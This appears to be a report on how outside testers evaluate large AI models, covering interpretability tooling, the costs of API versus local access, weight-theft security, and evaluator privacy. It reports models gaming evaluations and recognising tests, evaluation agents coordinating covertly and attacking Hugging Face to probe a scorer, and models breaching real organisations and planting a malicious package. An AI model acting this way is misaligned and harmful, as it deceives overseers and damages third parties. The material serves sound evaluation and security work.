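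Goodfire modified SGLang to read activations just after the GPUs combine their results. The company ran the model on existing text, which a model can process many tokens at a time, and moved the activations to disk in the background so that the model could keep running. One node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so 3 billion tokens take one node about 60 hours, or ten nodes six hours. Saving the activations from every layer of Kimi K3 at the same speed would require writing about 19 GB to disk every second.

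### Plugins for vLLM

AISI has released a plugin, *vLLM-Lens*, that spares testers most of this work. A tester adds an instruction to a request, such as "return the activations from layer 40" or "add this steering vector". The plugin uses vLLM's records to find which tokens belong to which request, so it can steer one prompt while reading activations from another in the same batch. According to its documentation, *vLLM-lens*, the plugin also supports adapters, including ones that turn a model into an activation verbaliser much like the one Anthropic used on Mythos Preview.

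In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU, saving one layer's activations made vLLM about 20% slower. The plugin was still eight times as fast as the standard Transformers library. AISI ran this comparison on the cluster it had optimised the plugin for. It also acknowledges that a new version of a rival tool, nnsight, was as fast as the plugin in a provisional test on one GPU.

The plugin reads and edits only the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a typical model adds its output. A separate plugin, *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), can also record attention, or how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. One published method uses attention to detect planted instructions.

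In a typical model, a steering edit stays in the residual stream, the running total that all later layers read. vLLM's developers explain that in Kimi K3, the attention and expert parts of each layer instead receive a weighted mix of up to nine earlier results, with weights that depend on the token. Later layers could therefore give the edited part more or less weight, which probably makes the strength of an edit harder to control.

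vLLM-Lens copies activations from one GPU because all the GPUs that share a layer normally hold the same residual stream. But in some of vLLM's layouts for Kimi K3, each GPU keeps only its own share of the prompt's tokens, so a tool that read one GPU would miss the rest. A tester should check that the number of activations matches the number of tokens.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

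Researchers without enough GPUs can use a shared copy of an open-weight model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a free Python package, and NDIF, the service it works with. Researchers write experiments in NNsight as if the model were on their own computer. In one example, the code raises three values in a layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

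NNsight records the steps of an experiment as a graph instead of running them immediately. It then sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which already has the model loaded. NDIF inserts the steps into the model's computation and returns only the results that the researcher asked to save, so large sets of activations don't have to cross the internet. Researchers can also use this method for gradients and training loops. Because each experiment's changes are temporary, many people can share one copy of the model.

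In the team's tests, remote experiments ran faster than local ones for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Loading a model remotely took almost no time, while loading time on a researcher's own node grew with the size of the model. The largest model tested had 66 billion parameters, though the service can split much larger models among many GPUs.

Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Access keys are free, and NDIF hosts several Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. The largest model on NDIF's front page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Researchers can also request other models, including versions saved partway through training.

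A shared service brings back some of the drawbacks of remote testing, including the risk that the operator will withdraw it. Goodfire, for example, offered a feature dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B through an API but discontinued the API by February 2026, according to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The dictionary is still listed on Neuronpedia, which hosts dictionaries for many open models.

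### The largest models studied so far

AISI used vLLM-Lens to run three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples with several models. Its nodes had four H100s each, half the usual number.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 4 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 20 | 5 | 5 min 43 s |
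| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 | 4 min 26 s |

Kimi K2.5 used about nine times as much GPU time as gpt-oss-120b, but the whole test still took less than five minutes. Once a large model is running, applying probes to a few hundred samples is quick.

AISI staff have also used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in GLM-5. Goodfire extended dictionaries and steering to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, and could turn features up or down while the model was still writing its chain of thought.

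All of these models are much smaller than Kimi K3. One node of eight B300s has enough memory to probe and steer Kimi K3, run gradient searches on short prompts and train small adapters. The tester may still have to write some of the software, since vLLM-Lens doesn't calculate gradients. On older GPUs, even probing takes several nodes. Collecting data for a feature dictionary is possible on one node but takes days, so several nodes are better. Most outside testers can realistically do full fine-tuning only on much smaller models, such as the 8-billion-parameter ones that Che and colleagues used.

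### Do findings from a smaller model carry over?

Most research on model internals has used small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores about 25%. Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues assessed had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Both surveys predate the current trillion-parameter models.

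Some behaviour may appear only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found signs that GLM-5 games evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognises them, but did not find the same in smaller models. Size may not be the cause, since the models presumably also differed in training, but a tester who studied only the smaller models would have missed this behaviour.

Methods may also need to change. When Goodfire steered the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, edits failed at the very start of the chain of thought and worked only after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* also reports that pushing some features too far made R1 return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire hadn't seen either effect in models without a chain of thought. These are early observations, and the effects may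 come from R1's reasoning training rather than its size. But a tester who tried one strong edit on R1 could wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect.

A smaller relative may also share less with the large model than its name suggests. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a Llama model to imitate R1's text. Its activation vectors differ in length from R1's, so a probe or steering vector trained on it can't be applied to R1. The tester can reuse the prompts and the procedure but has to train a new probe or steering vector on the large model.

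Small models are still useful for comparing methods with less compute. But a probe's failure on a small model is weak evidence that it would fail on the large one, and finding no problem in the small model doesn't show that a larger model in the same family has none.

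## Which route costs less?

Either route works for a test that needs only prompts and replies, and which one is cheaper depends mainly on how busy the tester can keep the hardware. An API charges for each token, while a rented cluster costs the same every hour, even when it is downloading files or sitting idle while the tester fixes a bug.

### What the tester pays for

Moonshot's own site lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, $3 per million input tokens, and $0.30 per million input tokens still cached from an earlier request (Kimi, 2026). The chain of thought counts as output, and Kimi K3 always writes one. When Hyperstack asked it "Who are you? One sentence", 109 of the 135 output tokens were chain of thought.

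A tester who uses a local copy starts paying before the model gives its first reply. Hyperstack estimates that getting Kimi K3 running on 32 H100s takes about 52 minutes and costs $55, including $34 for the time spent downloading the weights. Deleting the machines also deletes the files, so the tester must either pay to store them between sessions or pay to download them again.

A local copy also takes engineers' time to set up and check, and so does API access. Epoch AI says that trying to reproduce known scores through outside hosts is laborious and costly, and is one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long.

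### How fast a copy must run to break even

A copy breaks even when the text it generates in an hour would cost as much through the API as the hour's rent. If $H$ is the cluster's hourly price and $p$ is the API's price per output token, the copy needs to generate this many tokens per second:

$$T = \frac{H}{3{,}600 \times p}$$

Hyperstack's cluster cost $64 an hour, so $T$ is 64 / (3,600 × 0.000015), or about 1,185 tokens a second. The $64 is a spot price, so Hyperstack can take the machines back when it needs them. Without that condition, the cluster costs $80 an hour and has to generate 1,481 tokens a second.

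Hyperstack measured 14 tokens a second with four requests running. At that speed, a million output tokens cost $1,270, about 85 times the API price. Running more requests at once would have lowered the cost, but not to the API price. The server accepted at most 49, and even if each had run as fast as a single request did alone, the total would have been only 284 tokens a second. Hyperstack chose this set-up for a quick, cheap start, so a better layout would lower the cost per token.

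Newer hardware changes the cost comparison. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports 2,073 output tokens a second from eight B300s with 64 requests running, or $6.65 per million output tokens. The test used Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, but the two models' files are the same size, so K3 probably runs at a similar speed. Spheron and Lambda both rent out GPUs and have an interest in their results, but Lambda got only 298 tokens a second from 16 B200s running Kimi K3 itself.

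The table compares these speeds with what each cluster needs. It also includes Amazon's prepaid H100 servers, which cost $47.76 an hour for eight cards, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

| Hardware and price source | Price per hour | Output tokens per second to break even | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s, spot (Hyperstack) | $64.00 | 1,185 | 14, with 4 requests |
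| 32 H100s, Amazon prepaid (IntuitionLabs) | $191.03 | 3,538 | – |
| 16 B200s, spot (Spheron) | $83.52 | 1,547 | 298, with 32 requests (Lambda) |
| 8 B300s, spot (Spheron) | $53.92 | 999 | 2,073, with 64 requests (K3.1 Pro) |

The break-even speeds count only output. In Lambda's test, each prompt had 8,192 tokens and each reply 2,048, and the API would have charged for the prompts too. With $r$ input tokens for every output token, $p$ becomes:

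$$p = p_{\text{out}} + r \times p_{\text{in}}$$

Here $r$ is 4, so $p$ is $15 + 4 × $3 = $27 per million output tokens. The break-even speed falls from 1,547 to 859 tokens a second. Lambda's cluster was still slower than that, so the same work would have cost about a third as much through the API.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives a far lower price of $0.10 per million tokens. This isn't comparable with $15 because it covers input as well as output tokens. The workload consists of recorded coding sessions, and most of each request comes from the cache, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* explains. The figure also assumes a price of $2.26 per GPU per hour, while Spheron charges $6.74. At Spheron's price, it would be about $0.31 per million tokens, roughly what Moonshot charges for cached input alone. Any real workload also includes output and new input,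 so a fully loaded node would still cost less than the API. The figures need some caution, though, because the same page gives a fastest time per output token of 0.0 milliseconds.

The workload can matter more than the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 3,976 tokens a second for each B200, counting input and output. Lambda's B200s reached 93 each on random text, which caching could not speed up, but the software and the connections between GPUs may also have differed. A tester should time a small sample of the actual test before choosing a route.

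### Setup costs and idle hours

Even a fast copy has to earn back its fixed costs. If those are $F$, and the copy costs $c$ per output token while it is busy, it becomes cheaper than the API after $N$ tokens:

$$N = \frac{F}{p - c}$$

On eight B300s at $53.92 an hour, $c$ is about $7.22 per million tokens. If the model takes 52 minutes to start, as it did on Hyperstack's cluster, $F$ is $47 and $N$ is 6 million tokens. One pass through GPQA-Diamond at 20,000 tokens per answer produces about 4 million tokens, which would cost $59 through the API. The API is therefore cheaper for one pass, and the copy for two or more.

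That assumes everything works the first time. If an engineer spends 40 hours on setup at $100 an hour, $N$ rises to about 520 million tokens, or 131 passes.

Idle time also raises the local copy's cost per token. To match Moonshot's price, the B300 node has to run at its measured speed for about 48% of the hours the tester pays for. It will run slower towards the end of each batch, when only a few long replies are unfinished. Renting it for a month costs about $39,000, which would buy 2.6 billion output tokens from Moonshot.

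Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) concludes that hosting the model privately is cheaper only at a sustained high volume. This is right for someone who keeps a cluster running, but a tester who already has a working set-up and a large batch of questions could break even in under two hours and then delete the machines.

### The bill for a hacking exercise

UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at their simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so all ten could use up to one billion. At Moonshot's prices, a billion tokens cost $300 if they are all cached input, $3,000 if they are all new input and $15,000 if they are all output.

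Nearly all of an agent's tokens are input, because its software resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose the model's command and the result together add 1,000 tokens per step. By step 447, the conversation is 447,000 tokens long, and the requests total about 100 million tokens. Less than half of 1% of those tokens are new, and the rest could be read from a perfect cache.

The next table prices the full billion tokens with two different shares of output:

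| Share of input from the cache | 1% of tokens are output | 5% of tokens are output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,120 | $3,600 |
| 50% | $1,784 | $2,318 |
| 90% | $714 | $1,292 |
| 99% | $474 | $1,061 |

According to Hyperstack, Moonshot reports that its cache covers more than 90% of input in coding work, so $714 is a reasonable estimate for an agent that writes little. The estimate is based on list prices, not the institutes' bill, and assumes that cached tokens count in full toward the 100-million-token limit.

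Kimi's *Model Pricing* lists a separate charge for writing text into the cache. By default the text stays there for five minutes, and each reuse restarts the five minutes. If a hacking agent waits six minutes for a network scan, the service has to process the whole conversation again. At 400,000 tokens, input for the next step then costs $1.20 instead of $0.12. Moonshot also offers a one-hour cache, which suits slow tools better.

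The same $714 would pay for 13 hours on eight B300s. If all ten attempts run at once and each generates a million tokens at 50 tokens a second, generation takes 5.6 hours. That leaves more than seven hours for starting the model, reading input and waiting for tools, so the local copy could easily be cheaper. Running the attempts one after another would take 56 hours of generation and cost about $3,000. On Hyperstack's 32 H100s, the ten attempts would need more than eight days and $12,700, even if the cache had been big enough for such long conversations.

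### CAISI's servers and DeepSeek's prices

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200s and B200s, but used the developer's token prices when it compared the model's cost with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

The DeepSeek model was cheaper than the other model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved.

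These prices make sense for comparing what customers pay. If CAISI had used its own rental bill for DeepSeek, the result would have depended on how busy it kept its servers. But the comparison doesn't show what the evaluation cost CAISI, or what a company would pay to host its own copy of the model.

A local copy is also harder to justify on cost when the API is cheap. Eight H200s have enough memory for DeepSeek V4 Pro and cost about $26.56 an hour at Spheron's spot rate. If only output tokens are counted, the GPUs would have to generate 2,120 a second to match DeepSeek's API price, more than twice the break-even rate for Kimi K3 on eight B300s. If CAISI's servers were often idle, it probably paid more for its copy than DeepSeek would have charged.

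Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a test because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 cost about $0.94 per task at launch, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and about half as much as Opus 4.8.

### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

GPU rental prices have changed enough to reverse these comparisons. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, by which time hourly rentals of every type of GPU had sold out. The investor Tunguz reports that the price of the newer B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring.

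Rental prices have risen most steeply for the newest GPUs. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price for chips released since 2024 at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. For the group that includes the H100, the median rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Testers need the newest chips to run Kimi K3 well.

Companies also charge different prices for the same hardware. IntuitionLabs found H100s for as little as $1.49 an hour and as much as $6.98. For a cluster of 32, the break-even speed would be 883 tokens a second at the lower price and 4,136 at the higher one.

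Spot prices can double in a single afternoon, as Spheron's H100 price did. Spheron warns that if the provider takes back one GPU, the whole model stops, because each GPU holds different experts. The tester then has to reload the weights and repeat any unfinished work. Guaranteed machines avoid this risk, but the only suitable ones Spheron listed on 30 July 2026 were B200s, at $7.50 an hour each.

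Buying GPUs makes sense only for heavy, long-term use. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists one card at $25,000 to $35,000. Thirty-two would cost $800,000 to $1.1 million before servers, electricity and staff. Renting them continuously at Spheron's spot price would cost the same amount over 1.3 to 1.8 years.

### Who can afford each route

Government institutes can pay for both local copies and remote access. CAISI rents recent GPUs and uses commercial APIs, and the UK's AISI has a cluster on which it has run trillion-parameter models. They also limit how much they spend on each test. CAISI allowed up to a million tokens, weighted by type, for each attempt at its hacking and program-translation tasks, and half that for each attempt at a software repair.

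Independent evaluators often have to do fewer runs to save money. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it averaged four runs of GPQA-Diamond "for cost reasons", instead of the usual 8 to 32. At Kimi K3's prices and 20,000 tokens per answer, comparing ten hosts would cost about $2,400 with four runs each and $19,000 with 32. With fewer runs, it is harder to tell whether a low score is due to a faulty host or ordinary variation.

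A university group can usually afford a few hundred dollars for an API test, and may be able to afford a day on eight B300s, which costs about $1,300. A month costs $39,000, which is beyond many research budgets. Groups with access to a university cluster don't pay hourly rent, but they may have to queue for older GPUs that can't hold the largest models. Smaller models cost much less to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on eight H100s, which cost about $18 an hour at Spheron's spot price.

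Free credits can cover part of an API bill, but they make the tester dependent on whoever provides them. OpenRouter paid for the experiments that Epoch AI ran on its platform. Epoch AI kept editorial control and publicly reported faults in OpenRouter's connections to hosts, including a failure to pass the reasoning setting to Amazon Bedrock. This is good evidence that sponsorship did not suppress criticism in this case.

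The conflict is greater when the sponsor developed the model. A developer can refuse to renew credits after an unwelcome result, and a tester who expects this may avoid certain questions. Credits also lead researchers to study the models of companies that offer them. They may not cover the full cost, either. A $1,000 grant would cover the ten hacking attempts if 90% of the input came from the cache, but less than a third of the bill if none of it did.

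A tester who loses credits for an open-weight model can move to another host or rent GPUs for a few hours. If the model is closed, the tester has to pay the developer's price or stop, and paying won't by itself replace any special access the developer provided with the credits.

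## What are the security risks of each route?

If a developer gives a tester a copy of a closed model, thieves have another place to steal it from. Remote testing keeps the weights on the developer's machines but lets the operator see the tester's questions. On either route, a capable model that escapes its test environment can damage unrelated systems.

### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes 38 methods attackers might use to steal a closed model, from phishing to an armed break-in. One of them is to find an additional, less secure copy. Strong protection at the developer's data centre doesn't help if a thief can take the same files from a tester's server.

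An example with invented numbers shows how much the weakest copy matters. If $q_i$ is the chance that a thief succeeds at location $i$ in a given year, and the locations are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i)$$

Suppose the chance of a breach is 2% at the developer and 10% at a tester. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. With five testers, it is 42.1%. If the developer halved its risk to 1%, the total would fall only to 41.5%.

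A developer can cancel a stolen password but can't recall stolen weights, which the thief can run without any safeguards. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers, much as a developer would have to share a closed model with outside testers.

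A stolen copy can also help competitors build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, and notes that weights can reveal some of these. Testers can also pass on such knowledge without a copy. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

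RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public, since a thief who wants Kimi K3 can download it. The exception is a version that the tester has changed. If a tester fine-tunes an open-weight model to bring out its hacking skills, the result may be more dangerous than anything on Hugging Face. It may also be very easy to steal, because a small set of adapters for Kimi K3, with four in each layer, would take up about 170 MB at two bytes per number.

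### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Restricted access to the weights, a log of who used them, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a security review by an outside firm, qualified staff on call at all times |
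| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights, no machines shared with other organisations, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, armed guards, eight independent layers of defence |

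In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force has since been working to turn it into a standard that companies can adopt, according to the newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration*. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are between SL2 and SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. This is one person's guess, because developers don't publish their levels.

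Anthropic's stated security aims come close to SL3. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy behind these controls, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covered criminal groups and ordinary insider risk but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

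RAND doesn't rate any organisations, so we have to judge a tester's level from the requirements. A university group or small nonprofit that rents cloud servers, restricts access and uses multifactor login probably meets most of SL1. It could reach SL2 by paying for an outside security review and round-the-clock security cover. SL3 is much harder because it requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of all staff if that is more. A nonprofit with 30 employees would have to nearly double in size to meet that requirement.

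A typical outside tester is therefore probably at SL1 or SL2, below the level at which a developer could reasonably expect to stop a criminal gang. Some testers are better placed, such as Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-authored RAND's report, and government institutes, which may be able to call on their countries' security services. But government backing doesn't guarantee security, since RAND's examples of severe breaches include breaches at several US intelligence agencies.

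A developer following RAND's benchmarks at the higher security levels couldn't hand over an ordinary copy of the model. At SL3, no third-party service may access the weights, and at SL4, no third party may access them at all. RAND adds that popular software for studying model internals fails the SL3 benchmark even when used inside the company, because it gives users full access to the weights.

### How quickly a model can leave the building

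Kimi K3's 1,561 GB, or about 1.56 TB, can stand in for the unpublished size of a closed model. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common in offices, copying it takes:

$$t = \frac{1{,}561 \times 10^9 \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^9 \text{ bits per second}} = 12{,}488 \text{ s} \approx 3.5 \text{ hours}$$

A thief who got in during the evening could finish sending out the model before anyone arrived the next morning. Data centres have much faster connections. Each of Hyperstack's nodes received the whole model in about 32 minutes, and a thief with an equally fast outgoing link could send it out in the same time.

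Sending a tester only the model's replies takes far less data than sending the weights. One pass through GPQA-Diamond at 20,000 tokens per answer produces about 16 MB of text, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of the weights. Limits on outgoing traffic can therefore allow normal replies while making it very slow to copy the weights.

As one option for SL3, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a secure server but limiting the total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, so that stealing the whole model would take more than a century. For Kimi K3, the limit would be 15.6 GB a year, or about 4,000 bits a second.

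RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one person would need 130 years to copy out Kimi K3. But 50 people using their full quotas could do it in 2.6 years, and their combined output would be far above the 1% limit. The quota therefore gives good protection only if an attacker controls no more than a few accounts.

A thief may not need the whole model. RAND says that 4-bit copies still work well, and that part of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends setting traffic limits as if the useful part were at most a tenth the size of the files. A tenth of Kimi K3 would cross the one-gigabit connection in 21 minutes. The adapters for a fine-tuned version would take less than two seconds, so traffic limits do little to protect them.

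Such limits would also restrict a tester who studies a closed model's internals. On Kimi K3, a 1 GB quota would cover one layer's activations for about 70,000 tokens, or a probe's scores for 500 million tokens. The tester would therefore have to run the probe next to the model and export only the scores.

Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of these limits in 2025. Its systems can block outgoing traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft, and the company hopes to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to finish before being detected. Some of RAND's experts considered the idea extremely useful, while others thought it was ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work. The limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive.

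### What an attacker can get through an API

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts the threats to remote evaluations by how capable the attacker must be and how deliberate the act is. They range from someone accidentally posting an API key in public, which lets anybody who finds it use the model, to a state's hackers breaking into the evaluation system and stealing the weights.

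A stolen access key is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can cancel it. But if the key gives access to a version of the model that never refuses, the thief can use that version until somebody notices. Cancelling the key doesn't take back any harmful instructions the thief has already obtained.

Log-probabilities in the replies can also reveal parts of the model's architecture. Competitors can distil the model by training another one on its replies, which copies some of its abilities but not its weights.

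RAND includes both kinds of attack among its 38 methods, but most of its experts said they were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks are. Getting the exact weights out through text alone is very slow. Each token from a vocabulary of 160,000 can carry at most 17.3 bits, so at 100 tokens a second, sending out all of Kimi K3 would take more than 200 years. RAND's more cautious estimate for that speed is that the theft would probably take months.

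### What the operator can do with the questions

An operator could keep a tester's questions and train on them, and the next model's score would then partly measure its memory of the test. A test of hacking or weapons knowledge may also contain information that the tester's government doesn't want a company to store.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks of abstract puzzles, keeps separate sets of questions partly to limit leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions, while the organisers held back the fully private set. The semi-private questions are unpublished, but the organisers acknowledge that sending them to commercial APIs could leak them. If the organisers had the model's weights, they could run the fully private test on a machine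 with no connection to the developer.

CAISI ran local copies of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models, so it didn't have to send the PortBench tasks to those developers. It did have to send the same tasks to the companies whose cloud APIs served the American models.

An operator could also recognise the tester and make the model behave better during the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel and other signals. An AI developer usually knows when an outside test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it wouldn't need such signals. Bucknall and colleagues raise this as a possibility and don't accuse any developer of doing it.

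The tester may also lose access, perhaps because of the operator's defences against theft and misuse. RAND recommends that developers at SL3 look for jailbreaks, questions about dangerous subjects and unusually large numbers of queries, and suspend accounts after severe attempts. A safety tester may try jailbreaks, ask such questions and send that many queries within a few hours. Testers can ask for an exemption in advance, but the operator then learns who they are and when they will start.

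A local copy avoids these problems, except that a cloud company may have access to rented machines. However, it exposes the tester to attacks hidden in downloaded software. RAND includes deliberate tampering with machine-learning software in its list of attack methods, and a tester who installs a new serving program in a hurry is especially vulnerable.

### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside testing of closed models needs to protect both sides' secrets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ what it needs to know about the test. $P_E$ and $R_E$ are the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem if:

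$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

Each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. Suppose a tester wants to read a closed model's activations while asking it secret questions about hacking. The developer worries that the activations could help someone reconstruct the model. The developer also wants to check that the tester is following the agreed rules, which is easiest to do by reading the questions.

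Bucknall and colleagues find that most proposals for deeper access protect only the developer. In one design, the developer reads and approves all of the tester's code before running it. This protects the weights but reveals the tester's questions and method to the developer. The logs that Charnock and colleagues recommend for preventing misuse could cause the same problem if they recorded the tester's prompts.

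Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what a customer sends. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this option or could verify that a developer keeps the promise. Evaluators are in a weak position to demand it, because outside testing is mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. A badly written law could create the opposite problem by forcing developers to give access that puts their models at risk.

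One objection to secret tests is that they are hard to trust, because outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest having an official body accredit evaluators and publishing more about tests on less sensitive subjects.

Developers who know what a test involves may also be able to improve it. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information and access. That would preserve the evaluators' independence, although they might spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. This is only a partial answer, because a developer that doesn't know what the evaluators are looking for may not know which information would help them.

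Giving the tester a copy of a closed model would protect the questions but would create the theft risk described above. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. Developers may resist giving up that much control, and the intermediary would also have to be secure. Secure enclaves are a technical alternative.

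Open-weight models avoid most of this conflict. The developer has already released the weights, so a tester can both read the activations and keep the questions private.

### When a model under test acts on real systems

When a model works as an agent, testers usually run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with practice targets. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations during tests that should have been contained.

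From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

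On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious package from Mythos 5 on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems.

These were closed models, which a developer can stop on its own servers at any time. In the Hugging Face case, that didn't help until OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. A tester with a local copy could make the same mistakes when setting up a sandbox, and the developer would be unable to see the problem or intervene.

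In a remote test, the tester can stop the agent by shutting down the software that carries out its commands, and the operator can stop it by no longer answering requests. The operator can also stop many tests at once. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations. Such a halt can protect the public, but it also prevents outside testers from finishing their work.

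With a local copy, the tester may be the only one who can stop the model. If the copy is on rented machines, the cloud company can switch them off, but it may not know what is running on them. A tester who leaves an agent running overnight therefore needs automatic limits and someone on call.

A local copy allows stronger isolation than remote access because the tester can put the model, the agent software and the practice targets on a network with no outside connection. A remote test needs at least a link to the API, so the tester has to allow that traffic and block everything else. If the local model is closed, the tester also needs to keep the sandbox separate from the machines that store the weights. Otherwise, an agent that broke out could send the weights to an outside server.

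At SL4, RAND describes a check in which developers install software that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address from within the protected system. RAND intends this to find ways of stealing weights, but testers could use the same software to look for gaps in a sandbox before running a model there. The software can find only the gaps it has been programmed to look for, and a model that is good at hacking may find others.

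## Can outsiders get the same findings without holding a copy?

A developer can run any experiment on a closed model that an outsider could run on a copy, so a cooperative developer can give outsiders nearly all the same findings. Outsiders may also learn things they couldn't learn from a copy, such as whether the company's monitoring works. But they have to trust others more, because someone else controls the machine, the model or the release of the results.

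Four arrangements sit between an ordinary API and a copy:

| Arrangement | Methods it permits | What can leak | Whom the tester must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with extra access | Whatever the developer builds, from unfiltered prompting to probes, steering and fine-tuning | The tester's questions, and details of the model's design or weights | The developer, for every result |
| Secure room at the developer | Anything that the developer's own tools and computers support | Whatever the tester types, and whatever the tester remembers afterwards | The developer, though the tester can inspect more |
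| Secure enclave | Experiments that both sides approved in advance | The agreed results, and anything that escapes through a flaw | The chip maker and the people who checked the code |
| Embedded evaluators | Tests, logs, source code and interviews, as far as the contract allows | The developer's unrelated secrets, and the evaluators' methods | The developer, to show them complete records |

### An API that reaches further into the model

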